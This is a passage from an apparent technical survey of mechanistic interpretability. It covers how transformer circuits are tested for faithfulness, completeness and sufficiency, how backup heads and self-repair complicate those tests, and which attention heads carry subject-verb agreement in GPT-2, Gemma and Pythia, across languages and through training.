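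The first addition covered several first-layer heads that attend largely to their own position. These heads write transformed copies of the current token, which the induction heads read along with the original embedding. Including these copies raised the figure for values to 86.2% and for queries to 72.6%. The figure for keys barely rose, which suggested that the keys contained information from further back. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the induction heads can match a sequence such as A₁ A₂ instead of a single token.

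To find what was missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the restricted model did worse than the original. Many were names that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in an article about music festivals. They proposed that head 1.5 also does something cruder, which they call parroting. It copies earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, whatever came before them. The unexplained effect was much larger on tokens where copying any earlier token helps (0.777) than on tokens where induction helps (0.219). Adding the paths needed for parroting brought the explained share of the effect to its final value of 73.5%. "Induction head" therefore describes only part of what head 1.5 does, and about a quarter of the effect remains unexplained.

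Even with a perfect score, the list of paths may be incomplete. Suppose five identical heads each promote one form of the verb, and the majority determines the output. A hypothesis that names any three of them explains 100% of the effect, since corrupting the other two never changes the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore describe the AUE as a measure of whether the chosen paths are sufficient, and it does not test whether any are missing.

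### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues traced 26 heads back from the output on the *John* and *Mary* task. They proposed separate tests for whether these heads suffice, whether any are missing, and whether any are unnecessary. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other head gives its average output over the prompts with three unrelated names. $M$ is the whole model, and $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in $K$.

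A circuit $C$ is faithful to the whole model $M$ if $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the logit difference. The gap was 0.46 and the whole model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

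If the circuit leaves out a backup head, removing the main heads from both the circuit and the model ruins the circuit's performance but not the model's, and the gap between them is large. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups such as the name movers, and subsets built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The circuit did well on the first two kinds, but on the last the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These last subsets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has explained what they have in common.

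A circuit is minimal if every head $v$ in it makes a difference in at least some situation. That is, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which this quantity is large:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Every head passed, but the lowest scores were only about 1% of the model's logit difference. The test is also lenient because the researcher may choose whichever $K$ makes the head look most useful.

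The comparison with a simpler circuit is the best argument for using more than one criterion. Wang and colleagues built a version with only 13 heads, omitting, among others, the backup heads and the two heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, but on the adversarial subsets the two circuits did about equally badly.

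### Necessity and sufficiency

A faithfulness test has to ablate everything outside the circuit, which is awkward when the proposed circuit is a single head. For agreement, Yao and colleagues instead change only the component $C$ under study. Let $G^{\text{clean}}$ and $G^{\text{corr}}$ be the agreement gaps on the clean and corrupted prompts, both measured in favour of the clean prompt's verb. Then

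$$\text{Nec}(C)=\frac{G^{\text{clean}}-G^{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}}{G^{\text{clean}}},\qquad \text{Suff}(C)=\frac{G^{\text{clean}}-G^{C\leftarrow\text{corr}}}{G^{\text{clean}}-G^{\text{corr}}}$$

The necessity test replaces the component's output with its average output, and a score of 100% means that the model loses its preference entirely. The sufficiency test replaces it with the component's output on the corrupted prompt, and a score of 100% means that this replacement has as much effect as swapping the subject. Both are activation patching scores, because everything after the component is recomputed.

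If the heads' contributions add up and the two prompts are mirror images, the necessity and sufficiency scores are equal. Suppose the gap is 3 on one prompt and −3 on the other, and a head supplies 2 of the 3. Replacing the head's output with its average reduces the gap from 3 to 1, so its necessity is 2/3, or 67%. Replacing it with the head's output from the other prompt changes its contribution from 2 to −2 and the gap from 3 to −1. That is 4 of the 6 points between the two prompts, so its sufficiency is also 67%. When the scores differ, either the contributions do not add up or the model processes singular and plural subjects differently.

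A component can be sufficient in this sense without being able to do the task alone. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar swap on the name task, replacing the outputs of a set of heads at the last token and checking whether the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of three heads produced this change on more than 90% of prompts. This is consistent with the 26-head circuit, since the outputs of late heads already include the results of earlier heads' computations.

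Sampling error is another risk, particularly when a researcher tries many sets of heads on the same prompts and keeps the best. When He and colleagues set the success threshold half a percentage point above what any set of the permitted size could really achieve, estimates from 100 prompts would still have led them to conclude 38% of the time that some set passed. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was 16%. Their alternative draws fresh prompts until the evidence reaches a preset strength, and it made no such error in 3,600 trials in these models. The number of prompts it needs grows with the inverse square of the set's distance from the threshold, so a set that clears the threshold by half as much needs about four times as many.

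### How redundancy hides heads

Suppose that two heads each write 2 towards the plural verb after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, and that later layers limit the total to between −2 and 2. On a plural prompt the sum is 4, which is limited to 2. Each head's output averages 0 over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts.

| Heads changed | Total with average outputs | Total with outputs from the singular prompt |
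|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| One | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | −2 |

Removing either head alone leaves the behaviour intact, but removing both eliminates it, so each head has a necessity of 0% and the pair has a necessity of 100%. The swap works better here, giving each head a sufficiency of 50%, because the swapped head's wrong signal cancels the other head's correct one, whereas removing a head lets the other compensate.

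The example also shows why faithfulness can't detect a missing head. A circuit containing only one of the two heads still matches the model exactly when the other head's output is replaced with its average. The completeness test detects the omission, because removing the included head from both leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 2.

Redundancy in GPT-2 small is less tidy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching to the logits in the damaged model and found that other heads now supplied the name. Of the eight they labelled backup name movers, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours *John*, and one lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The choice of eight was partly arbitrary because it depended on a 2% threshold for effect size.

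In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a method for finding such backup heads. They ablate each candidate once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads, then rank candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. A head that has no effect until the name movers are removed ranks high, while a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. They also prove that scores from the intact model alone can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

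On the name task, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Because only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, some other heads still ranked near the top. To check that the result depended on removing these particular name movers, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that did similar damage at similar depth. Removing these matched sets instead lowered the figure to about 40%, no better than chance. The method's main limitation is that someone has to supply the first set of heads.

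### Self-repair in ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda measured this kind of compensation, which they call self-repair, across a million tokens of ordinary text instead of specially built prompts. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes did better with a head removed. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M makes large direct contributions, but their size had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head.

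Backup name movers have also been found to sometimes copy names to the output in ordinary text while the main name movers are intact. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role on one set of prompts. Similarly, in a grammatical task, a head that looks inactive after prepositional phrases might carry the subject's number after relative clauses.

Rushing and Nanda do not think this is a serious problem for finding circuits. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few heads matter far more than the rest, so underestimating a head's effect rarely removes an important head from the list. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be missed. This argument is weaker for narrow tasks, where compensation can be almost complete, as it was for the name movers.

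### Heads that push against the right answer

Some apparent repair occurs because removing a head also stops a later component from opposing it. Suppose that a head adds 1 logit to the right token and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has started to raise it. Rushing and Nanda found neurons of this kind in the last MLP of several models, with different neurons responsible on different prompts.

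*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, as a general check on copying. If earlier layers already predict a token, and that token appears earlier in the text, the head attends to it and reduces its logit. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact in GPT-2 small. Suppression hurts performance on the name task, where the copied name is correct, but improves the model's calibration overall. It also contributes to self-repair, because the head has less of a prediction to suppress when the name movers are removed. Copy suppression explained 39% of self-repair on one narrow task.

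Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works this way. Instead of simply deleting a component, they vary the strength $\lambda$ of its signal, with 1 as the normal value and 0 as no signal. They then measure the contribution $E$ of a later component:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means the later component contributes more as the first signal weakens. For example, if its own contribution is 1 and $\gamma$ is −0.8, it contributes 0.2 in the intact model and 1 after the ablation. The component would look like a backup switching on, even though its response to the signal had not changed.

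In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the line, all with a negative $\gamma$. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components also fitted it, mostly with a negative $\gamma$. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism, and the three heads that did not fit are a reason to keep some of that doubt. But where the line holds, partly weakening the name movers should be enough to reveal their backups.

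Opposing components, which push the model towards the wrong answer, complicate every test in this section. A circuit that leaves them out outperforms the model, so a circuit that recovers 120% of the logit difference is as unfaithful as one that recovers 80%. In subject-verb agreement, Yao and colleagues found five neurons in Pythia-1B that favour the wrong verb. Replacing all five neurons' activations with their averages increased the model's preference for the correct verb by 24.7%.

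### When the prompts change

Any circuit may hold only for the prompts used to find it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this limitation and make no claim about other inputs. A path can look unimportant because it has no effect on the chosen prompts, or because its effects on them happen to cancel out.

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict where the model would fail. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they expected that repeating the other name as well would confuse the model. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two mentions of John. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. These results matched the prediction, but they came from the full model rather than from the circuit run alone.

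In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on similar prompts that mentioned Mary one or two extra times.

| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original format) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
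| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure. On the original prompts, only the second *John* had an important route into the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit kept that route and averaged out the routes from all other words. On the new prompts, this ablation prevented the circuit from detecting that *Mary* was also repeated, which left *John* as the only detected repeat and so indicated that *Mary* was the answer.

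Repeating the path patching search on the new prompts found the same 26 heads, so the list of heads generalised well in this case. The map of which words feed those heads did not, as the number of connections rose from 110 to 120 with one extra mention and to 130 with two. The new circuits recovered between 76% and 80% of the model's logit difference.

The same mistake would be easy to make with agreement. If a circuit kept only the route from *keys* and averaged out the route from *cabinet*, it would produce the right verb even on prompts where the distractor misleads the model. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would rate this circuit highly, even though it doesn't reproduce the model's errors.

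Heads located in one copy of a model may not generalise to another copy. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seeds. All ten were at least 91% accurate on the name task, but the smallest set that could switch the answer contained one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, three heads in three runs, and five heads in the remaining run, where a search found no smaller set. For subject-verb agreement, the sets ranged from two to four heads.

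### Held-out sentences and control heads

Researchers can answer the objection about prompts by testing a circuit on text that wasn't used to find it. Yao and colleagues did this for a circuit of one attention head and 18 neurons in Pythia-1B. They found the circuit using prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", on which its sufficiency was 83%.

| Test material | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| New subject nouns | 82% |
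| New verbs | 85% |
| Subject relative clauses | 89% |
| Object relative clauses | 80% |
| No distractor | 78% |
| An adverb after the second noun | 42% |

The circuit also worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia, scoring 82%. When an adverb came between the subject and the verb, the model preferred the correct verb slightly more strongly than before, but the circuit accounted for less than half of that preference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons that turn the subject's number into a verb form work only directly after a noun phrase. Most of the other tests keep the verb in that position, so without the adverb prompts the circuit would have seemed more general than it is.

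Patching control heads tests whether any similar number of heads would have worked as well. Wessel (2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B completes patterns of arbitrary words, such as A B A, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. Copying the outputs of 16 heads from a prompt with ten examples into one with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. When the outputs came from random heads outside the circuit, accuracy was below 1%.

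Random heads are an easy control to beat, because most heads do very little on any given task. Gong and colleagues used a harder control, matched sets of heads that disturb the model about as much as the real circuit does, but neither control can show that a circuit is complete.

Changing everything except the circuit comes closer to testing whether the circuit suffices. Yao and colleagues left their 18 neurons alone and replaced the activations of all the other neurons at the same positions and layers with values from prompts whose subject had the opposite number. The average preference for the right verb barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.54. This is good evidence that few important neurons are missing from those layers. The experiment left other attention heads untouched, so it does not rule out that some of them matter too.

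## Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, Gemma and multilingual models

The main studies of agreement in these models used activation patching rather than path patching, so their scores are total effects. Finlayson and colleagues swapped the values of single neurons in GPT-2. Africa swapped the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, and Gidi and colleagues did the same in larger models across 29 languages. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compared English and Spanish in Gemma 2B.

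| Study | Models | Example of a prompt pair | What they swapped | Strongest heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | GPT-2 in five sizes, Transformer-XL, XLNet | The mother / mothers behind the cars | Mainly single neurons | None consistent |
| Africa | GPT-2 small | Alice / Alice and Bob | Single heads | 11.7 |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Gemma 2B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 7B | The executive / executives that embarrassed the manager | Single heads at the last word | 13.7, 19.3 and 22.6, one per model |
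| Gidi and colleagues | Six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters | Conjugation of the verb … : I / he | Single heads | Compared across languages within each model |

The prompts differ in the distance between subject and verb, which matters for finding heads. In "Alice walks", the subject is the last word before the verb, so its number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The executives that embarrassed the manager have", four words separate the subject from the verb, so an attention head has to carry the number forward.

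### Neurons in GPT-2

Finlayson and colleagues tested six sentence types, with 300 prompts for each. In two, the verb directly follows its subject ("The athlete confuses" and "The friend that the lawyers like"). In the other four, one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause comes between the subject and the verb.

Their measure starts from $y$, the probability of the wrong verb divided by the probability of the right one. A neuron's effect is the average relative change in $y$ when that neuron alone takes its value from the prompt with the other subject number:

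$$\text{effect}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{neuron swapped}}}{y}\right]-1$$

If the right verb is 20 times as probable as the wrong one, $y$ is 0.05. A neuron that raises $y$ to 0.06 has an effect of 0.2. Swapping the subject had an effect of between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb came directly after it. A model would show an effect of 1,000 if it made the right verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one for both singular and plural subjects. Larger models did not have larger effects. Adverbs increased the effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while phrases containing another noun reduced it.

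The researchers then selected the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, these effects kept growing towards the last layer. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the last layer. Transformer-XL, another model that predicts text from left to right, showed the same two patterns. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that both models have two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

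The difference may have a simpler explanation if the researchers changed each neuron at the subject's position. No attention heads come after the last layer's neurons, so changing them there cannot affect a verb separated from the subject. When the subject is the last word before the verb, the same neurons feed directly into the logits for the verb. XLNet also fits this explanation. It predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, so it always has to move the subject's number, and its last-layer effects fell to about zero for every sentence type. Finlayson and colleagues instead attribute XLNet's single pattern to its training on shuffled word orders. If the simpler explanation is right, the two patterns reflect whether the number has to move, and GPT-2 may use the number in the same way once it is at the position that predicts the verb.

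Finlayson and colleagues' results for attention heads in GPT-2 small were inconclusive. Head 11.11 helped most consistently, but its effect was small, and head 10.9 worked against the swap in most sentences where other words separated the subject from the verb. The method may explain why the results were unclear. They followed Vig and colleagues, who replaced only a head's attention weights. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, a head that attends equally to *key* and *keys* would have had no effect, even if it copied the noun's number.

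### A proposed circuit in GPT-2 small

Africa looked for a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small. The prompts combine six two-way choices: singular or plural subject, name or pronoun, present or past tense, regular or irregular verb, with or without *not*, and with or without an opening word such as "Surprisingly". Each of the 64 combinations has 100 prompts, for a total of 6,400. The simplest prompt is "Alice", which the model should continue with *walks* rather than *walk*.

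The study first replaced each head's output with its output on a counterfactual prompt, such as one with a plural subject. Africa calls this path patching but does not describe freezing the later heads. Head 11.7 had the largest effect on the simplest prompts, and the heads with the second and fourth largest effects were also in layer 11.

Africa then ranked the heads by the size of their effects and went down the list, keeping each head that improved the circuit's accuracy. Africa replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with outputs from randomly chosen prompts. This search produced a circuit of 12 heads for singular names, which Africa expanded for each harder set of prompts. The last column of the table gives the share of the model's accuracy above 0.50 that the circuit kept.

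| Prompts | Heads (of 144) | Circuit's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 75% |
| Pronoun | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 18% |
| Plural | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Negation | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 7% |
| Past tense | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Opening word | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 68% |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 74% |
| Everything combined | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 60% |

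An accuracy of 0.53 is close to chance because the test offers only two verb forms, so random guessing would score 0.50 on average. On 100 prompts, guessing would score 0.53 or better about 31% of the time. The circuit for plural subjects therefore explains almost none of the model's behaviour. The circuit for the combined prompts does better, but it contains 87% of the model's heads, and leaving out the other 19 still lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points.

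The result for singular names is weaker evidence than it looks, because every prompt in that set has a singular subject. A circuit that always preferred verbs ending in *-s* would score 1.00 without using the subject. The comparison with the full model is also unreliable, because Africa reports the model's accuracy on these prompts as 0.70 in one table and 0.63 in another. Against the lower figure, the 12 heads do slightly better than the whole model.

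"Alice" is also a weak test of agreement. It is a single word, so it contains no distractor, and no head has to find the subject or move its number to a later position. Many of its natural continuations are not verbs, which may be why the model does so poorly. "Alice and Bob" ends in a singular name, but the model could get the right verb just by detecting *and*. The two prompts also differ in length, so their words do not line up for patching.

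Some of the other prompts do not test agreement. The verb is *walk* after both "Alice does not" and "Alice and Bob do not", because *does* or *do* agrees with the subject instead. The combined set includes negation, so the model's perfect score there does not depend on matching the verb to the subject. For "Surprisingly, Alice", the model chooses between *walks* and *walked*, which differ in tense.

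Africa also examined where the 12 heads attend in short sentences like "Alice walks". Head 1.1 attended strongly to *and*, and 0.8 and 1.0 spread their attention over all the earlier words. Many of the later heads attended mainly to the first word, which in these sentences is also the subject. Africa acknowledges that these heads may attend to the first word whatever it is and have nothing to do with agreement. Africa left out the MLPs and cautions against drawing conclusions from the circuits that did badly, since the greedy search may have missed some heads.

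Hanna and colleagues used a stricter setup for agreement in the same model. They sampled 2,000 sentences with varied structures and compared the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject to the total for verbs that don't. Connections outside the circuit carried values from a prompt whose subject had the opposite number. This makes the test harder to pass by accident, because the model can follow the wrong subject if the circuit carries no information about number. They looked for circuits that used 1% to 2% of the connections and kept at least 85% of the model's performance. Their aim was to compare search methods rather than to explain what individual heads do in agreement.

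### A number signal in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà used prompts that force the model to carry information about the subject's number to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the verb. For example, "The executive that embarrassed the manager" should be followed by *has*, and "The executives that embarrassed the manager" by *have*. They inserted activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured the change in the logit difference.

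The first experiment patched the whole residual stream at one word and layer at a time. In the early layers, patching it at the subject noun changed the verb. Attention heads carried the information to the last word at layer 13. When each head's output was patched at the last word, head 13.7 had the largest effect, followed by 17.4. Head 17.7 pushed the model towards the wrong verb.

Head 17.4 attends mainly to the subject noun, but 13.7 spreads its attention over the prompt. It may not need to attend to the noun, because *that* and *embarrassed* already contain information from the subject by the middle layers. If so, earlier heads copy the subject's number to those words, and 13.7 collects it from them. Patching heads only at the last word cannot find these earlier heads. Path patching into the values of 13.7 could find them, but the study did not try this.

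The researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the outputs of head 13.7 at the last word. Position along this direction clearly separated the prompts with singular subjects from those with plural ones. The head's main output on these prompts is therefore close to a single number whose sign depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

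Most of the direct contribution to the verb came from the MLPs in layers 13 to 16, and neuron 2069 in layer 13 contributed most within its MLP. Gemma calculates a neuron's value by multiplying two quantities:

$$\text{neuron}=g(x\cdot w_{\text{gate}})\times(x\cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream that the MLP receives, $g$ is a non-linear function, and the two $w$ vectors are learned weights. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can take large positive or negative values. Neuron 2069 promotes *are* and *were* when it is positive, and *is*, *has* and *was* when it is negative.

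The output of head 13.7 had a positive dot product with this neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ after plural subjects and a negative one after singular subjects. This suggests that the head passes on the subject's number and the neuron converts it into a verb form. The dot products show that the neuron can respond correctly to the head's signal, but not how much of the head's effect passes through it. Path patching from the head to the neuron would measure that.

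The same method found a similar head in two other models, 19.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 22.6 in Gemma 7B. All three models come from the same family, so this is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than a match in an unrelated model would be. *Learning to Agree* (Hanna, 2023) identified 6.4 as a head that carries grammatical number in Pythia-160M. Yao and colleagues found another in Pythia-1B, 13.7, which happens to have the same label as Gemma's.

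### Testing the English signal on Spanish verbs

For Spanish, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used pairs such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante" ("the engineer/engineers who helped the singer"). As in English, patching showed that heads 13.7 and 17.4 helped and head 17.7 hurt.

This comparison is not fully controlled, because the Spanish pairs differ in three words. The article, the noun and the verb *ayudaron* all show that the subject is plural, whereas in the English example only the noun does. Head 13.7 could be getting the number from the nearby verb instead of the subject.

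Finding the same head in both languages also leaves open whether it writes the same signal. The researchers tested this by taking the singular–plural direction $v$ from English prompts and adding it to the head's output on Spanish ones, or subtracting it:

$$\text{head}_{13.7}\leftarrow\text{head}_{13.7}\pm\alpha\,v_{\text{English}}$$

Adding the English direction made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it made the model prefer singular verbs after plural subjects. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same. In one example, the singular forms *era*, *es* and *fue* ("was", "is", "was") dropped out of the ten most likely tokens, and the plural forms *son* and *eran* ("are", "were") entered.

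This is good evidence that the later layers use the same direction for number in both languages. It is much stronger evidence than finding that a head matters in both, because a signal from one language changed the output in the other. But the test depends on $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the added signal. In the published version, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction from 50 English examples and scaled it to the length of the head's own output. In another version, they chose the scale using separate validation examples. Both versions show that a signal of this strength can change the verb, but not how much of the model's normal preference comes from head 13.7. In Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention reversed the preference for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular ones.

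The two languages share only part of the circuit. The MLP in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons, 1138, is active only after plural subjects, and it promotes plural verbs, such as the Italian *avevano* and the French *ont*, in several languages other than English. The model seems to use a common signal for number and then partly separate neurons to produce each language's verb forms.

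### Head maps in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues asked whether this sharing extends to more languages and depends on their grammar. In the contrasts they tested, the verb changes to match the subject in 24 of their 29 languages. It does not change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English it changes only in the third person singular. They used BLOOM-7B1, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. Apart from Gemma 7B, the models in the other agreement studies are smaller than all six.

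The prompts contrast *I* with *you*, *I* with *he*, *we* with *they*, and *he* with *they*, so most of them test grammatical person, and only the last tests number alone. For each contrast and direction, the researchers patched every head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run on 50 prompts. They measured both the normalised recovery defined earlier, which requires two different verb forms, and the rise in the logit of the clean prompt's verb. The second measure also works for Swedish, where *talar* is the right form of "speak" after every pronoun.

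The result for each language is a map with one score per head. To compare two languages, Gidi and colleagues took the absolute values of the scores and correlated the two maps. They compared languages only within the same model because head labels do not correspond across models.

The average correlation among languages that inflect their verbs was 0.59 under the first measure, so one map predicts about 35% of the variation in the other. The averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the contrast and the direction of patching, with values of 0.54 and 0.56 for the contrast between *he* and *they*. Individual comparisons varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The similarity was not limited to closely related languages and did not rise or fall consistently with model size.

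The maps for languages without verb inflection were much less similar, both to those for inflecting languages and to one another. English fell in between. In all six models, its map was closer to those for the inflecting languages in contrasts involving *he*, where English changes the verb, than in contrasts where the verb stays the same. This is the most informative result in the study because the language and the prompt template stay the same and only the need for agreement changes.

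However, part of the difference could come from noise. Replacing *jag* ("I") with *han* ("he") in Swedish leaves the correct verb form unchanged, so it may barely affect that verb's logit. Most scores in the map would then be small and unreliable, and two unreliable maps correlate poorly even if the same heads handle agreement in both languages. The same applies to English contrasts such as *I speak* and *you speak*. Comparing each map with a second one made from different prompts in the same language would show how much of the difference is noise.

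### What matching maps can establish

A high correlation shows that changing the same heads affects the verb in both languages. That rules out completely separate sets of heads for each language, but the heads could still do different things in each. Removing the signs from the scores makes such differences harder to detect. Suppose three heads score 0.4, 0.1 and 0 in Spanish, and −0.4, 0.1 and 0 in Italian. Without signs the two maps correlate perfectly, but with signs the correlation is −0.91, because the most important head helps in one language and hurts in the other.

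Gidi and colleagues therefore compared what the heads attend to. For heads among the top 20 in both languages, they calculated the share of attention on the pronoun, on the infinitive and on everything else. The profiles were very similar, with an average similarity score of about 0.93.

A high similarity score is easy to reach with only three categories. In inflecting languages, the top heads under the second measure gave 29% of their attention to the pronoun and 69% to words other than the pronoun and the infinitive, compared with 18% and 76% in non-inflecting languages. The researchers treat this as a clear contrast, yet the two average profiles have a similarity above 0.96 by either correlation or cosine similarity. Individual heads vary more than averages do, but a score of 0.93 is still weak evidence that two heads have the same function.

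The prompts limit the conclusions too, since the pronoun always comes near the end and there is no distractor. If the verb form is a single token, the pronoun is the last word of the prompt, so its person and number are already present at the position where the model predicts the verb. The heads that matter on these prompts may not be the ones that carry a subject's number across a relative clause in ordinary text.

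A direct test of shared computation would patch a head's output from one language into another, for example from a Spanish sentence with a plural subject into an Italian sentence with a singular one. If the model then predicted a plural Italian verb, the two languages would use the same signal as well as the same head. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's experiment with the English direction is a test of this kind, but it covers one pair of languages and one head in each model.

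## Agreement heads in Pythia and how they change during training

The agreement heads described so far all come from fully trained models. Pythia includes checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can test whether the same heads handled agreement earlier.

### Earlier work on Pythia-160M

In 2023, Hanna ran the ACDC edge search on Pythia-160M with sentence openings like "The customers the chef likes", which need a plural verb. In the resulting circuit, head 6.4 passes the subject's number to the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and directly to the logits. The head's output, when projected onto the vocabulary, promoted *are* and *were* in this example, along with the French *sont* and the Dutch *hebben*. Hanna presented this as work in progress and gave no score for how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains.

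Hanna also found that the model learned agreement between steps 100 and 10,000 of its 143,000 training steps, after which its performance barely changed. This result does not show whether the circuit stopped changing at that point too.

A year later, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that individual heads can change roles long after a model has learned a task. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training (roughly step 1,900) and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,000). Late in training, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in sequences such as numbers and days of the week, just as head 11.0 began to promote it more strongly. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes.

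The researchers then used path patching to test whether the model still performed the *John* and *Mary* task in the same way. At each checkpoint, they identified the current name movers, S-inhibition heads and other known types of head from their behaviour. For each stage of the circuit, they divided the effect of the heads of the expected type by the effect of all the heads that could act at that stage. If the expected heads account for 1.6 logits out of 2, the score is 80%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the logits. They stayed stable during training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so the sequence of operations persisted even when different heads carried it out.

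They did not run this test on agreement, where they found that the circuits consisted mostly of MLPs. Instead, they tracked only which components belonged to the circuit. To compare two checkpoints, they divided the number of components that the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 would score 15/25, or 60%. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable by this measure. But this measure counts every component equally, so it could miss a change in the most important head.

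### Scanning every head at each checkpoint

Yao and colleagues followed the agreement circuit through training in Pythia-1B and in ten Pythia-410M training runs with different random seeds. Their main prompts put a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". They combined 16 subject nouns with six prepositions and a singular or plural distractor, and compared *is*, *was* and *has* with *are*, *were* and *have*. The prompts in each pair differ only in the subject's number.

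Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to search for components and a separate 192 to evaluate them. The two sets share the same 16 subject nouns, so only the tests with new nouns, described earlier, show that the results extend to other words. They also built evaluation sets with relative clauses (192 pairs each) and with no distractor (32 pairs).

At each checkpoint, the heads are ranked by the lower of two scores, necessity and sufficiency. Both scores are total effects, measured by activation patching one head at a time at the last word of the prompt.

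Pythia-1B learned agreement early. It got both prompts right in 99.0% of pairs by step 2,000 and in 94.8% at the end of training. Over the same period, its average preference for the correct verb rose only slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48 in log-probability, while the heads responsible for agreement changed much more.

| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | under 2% |
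| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

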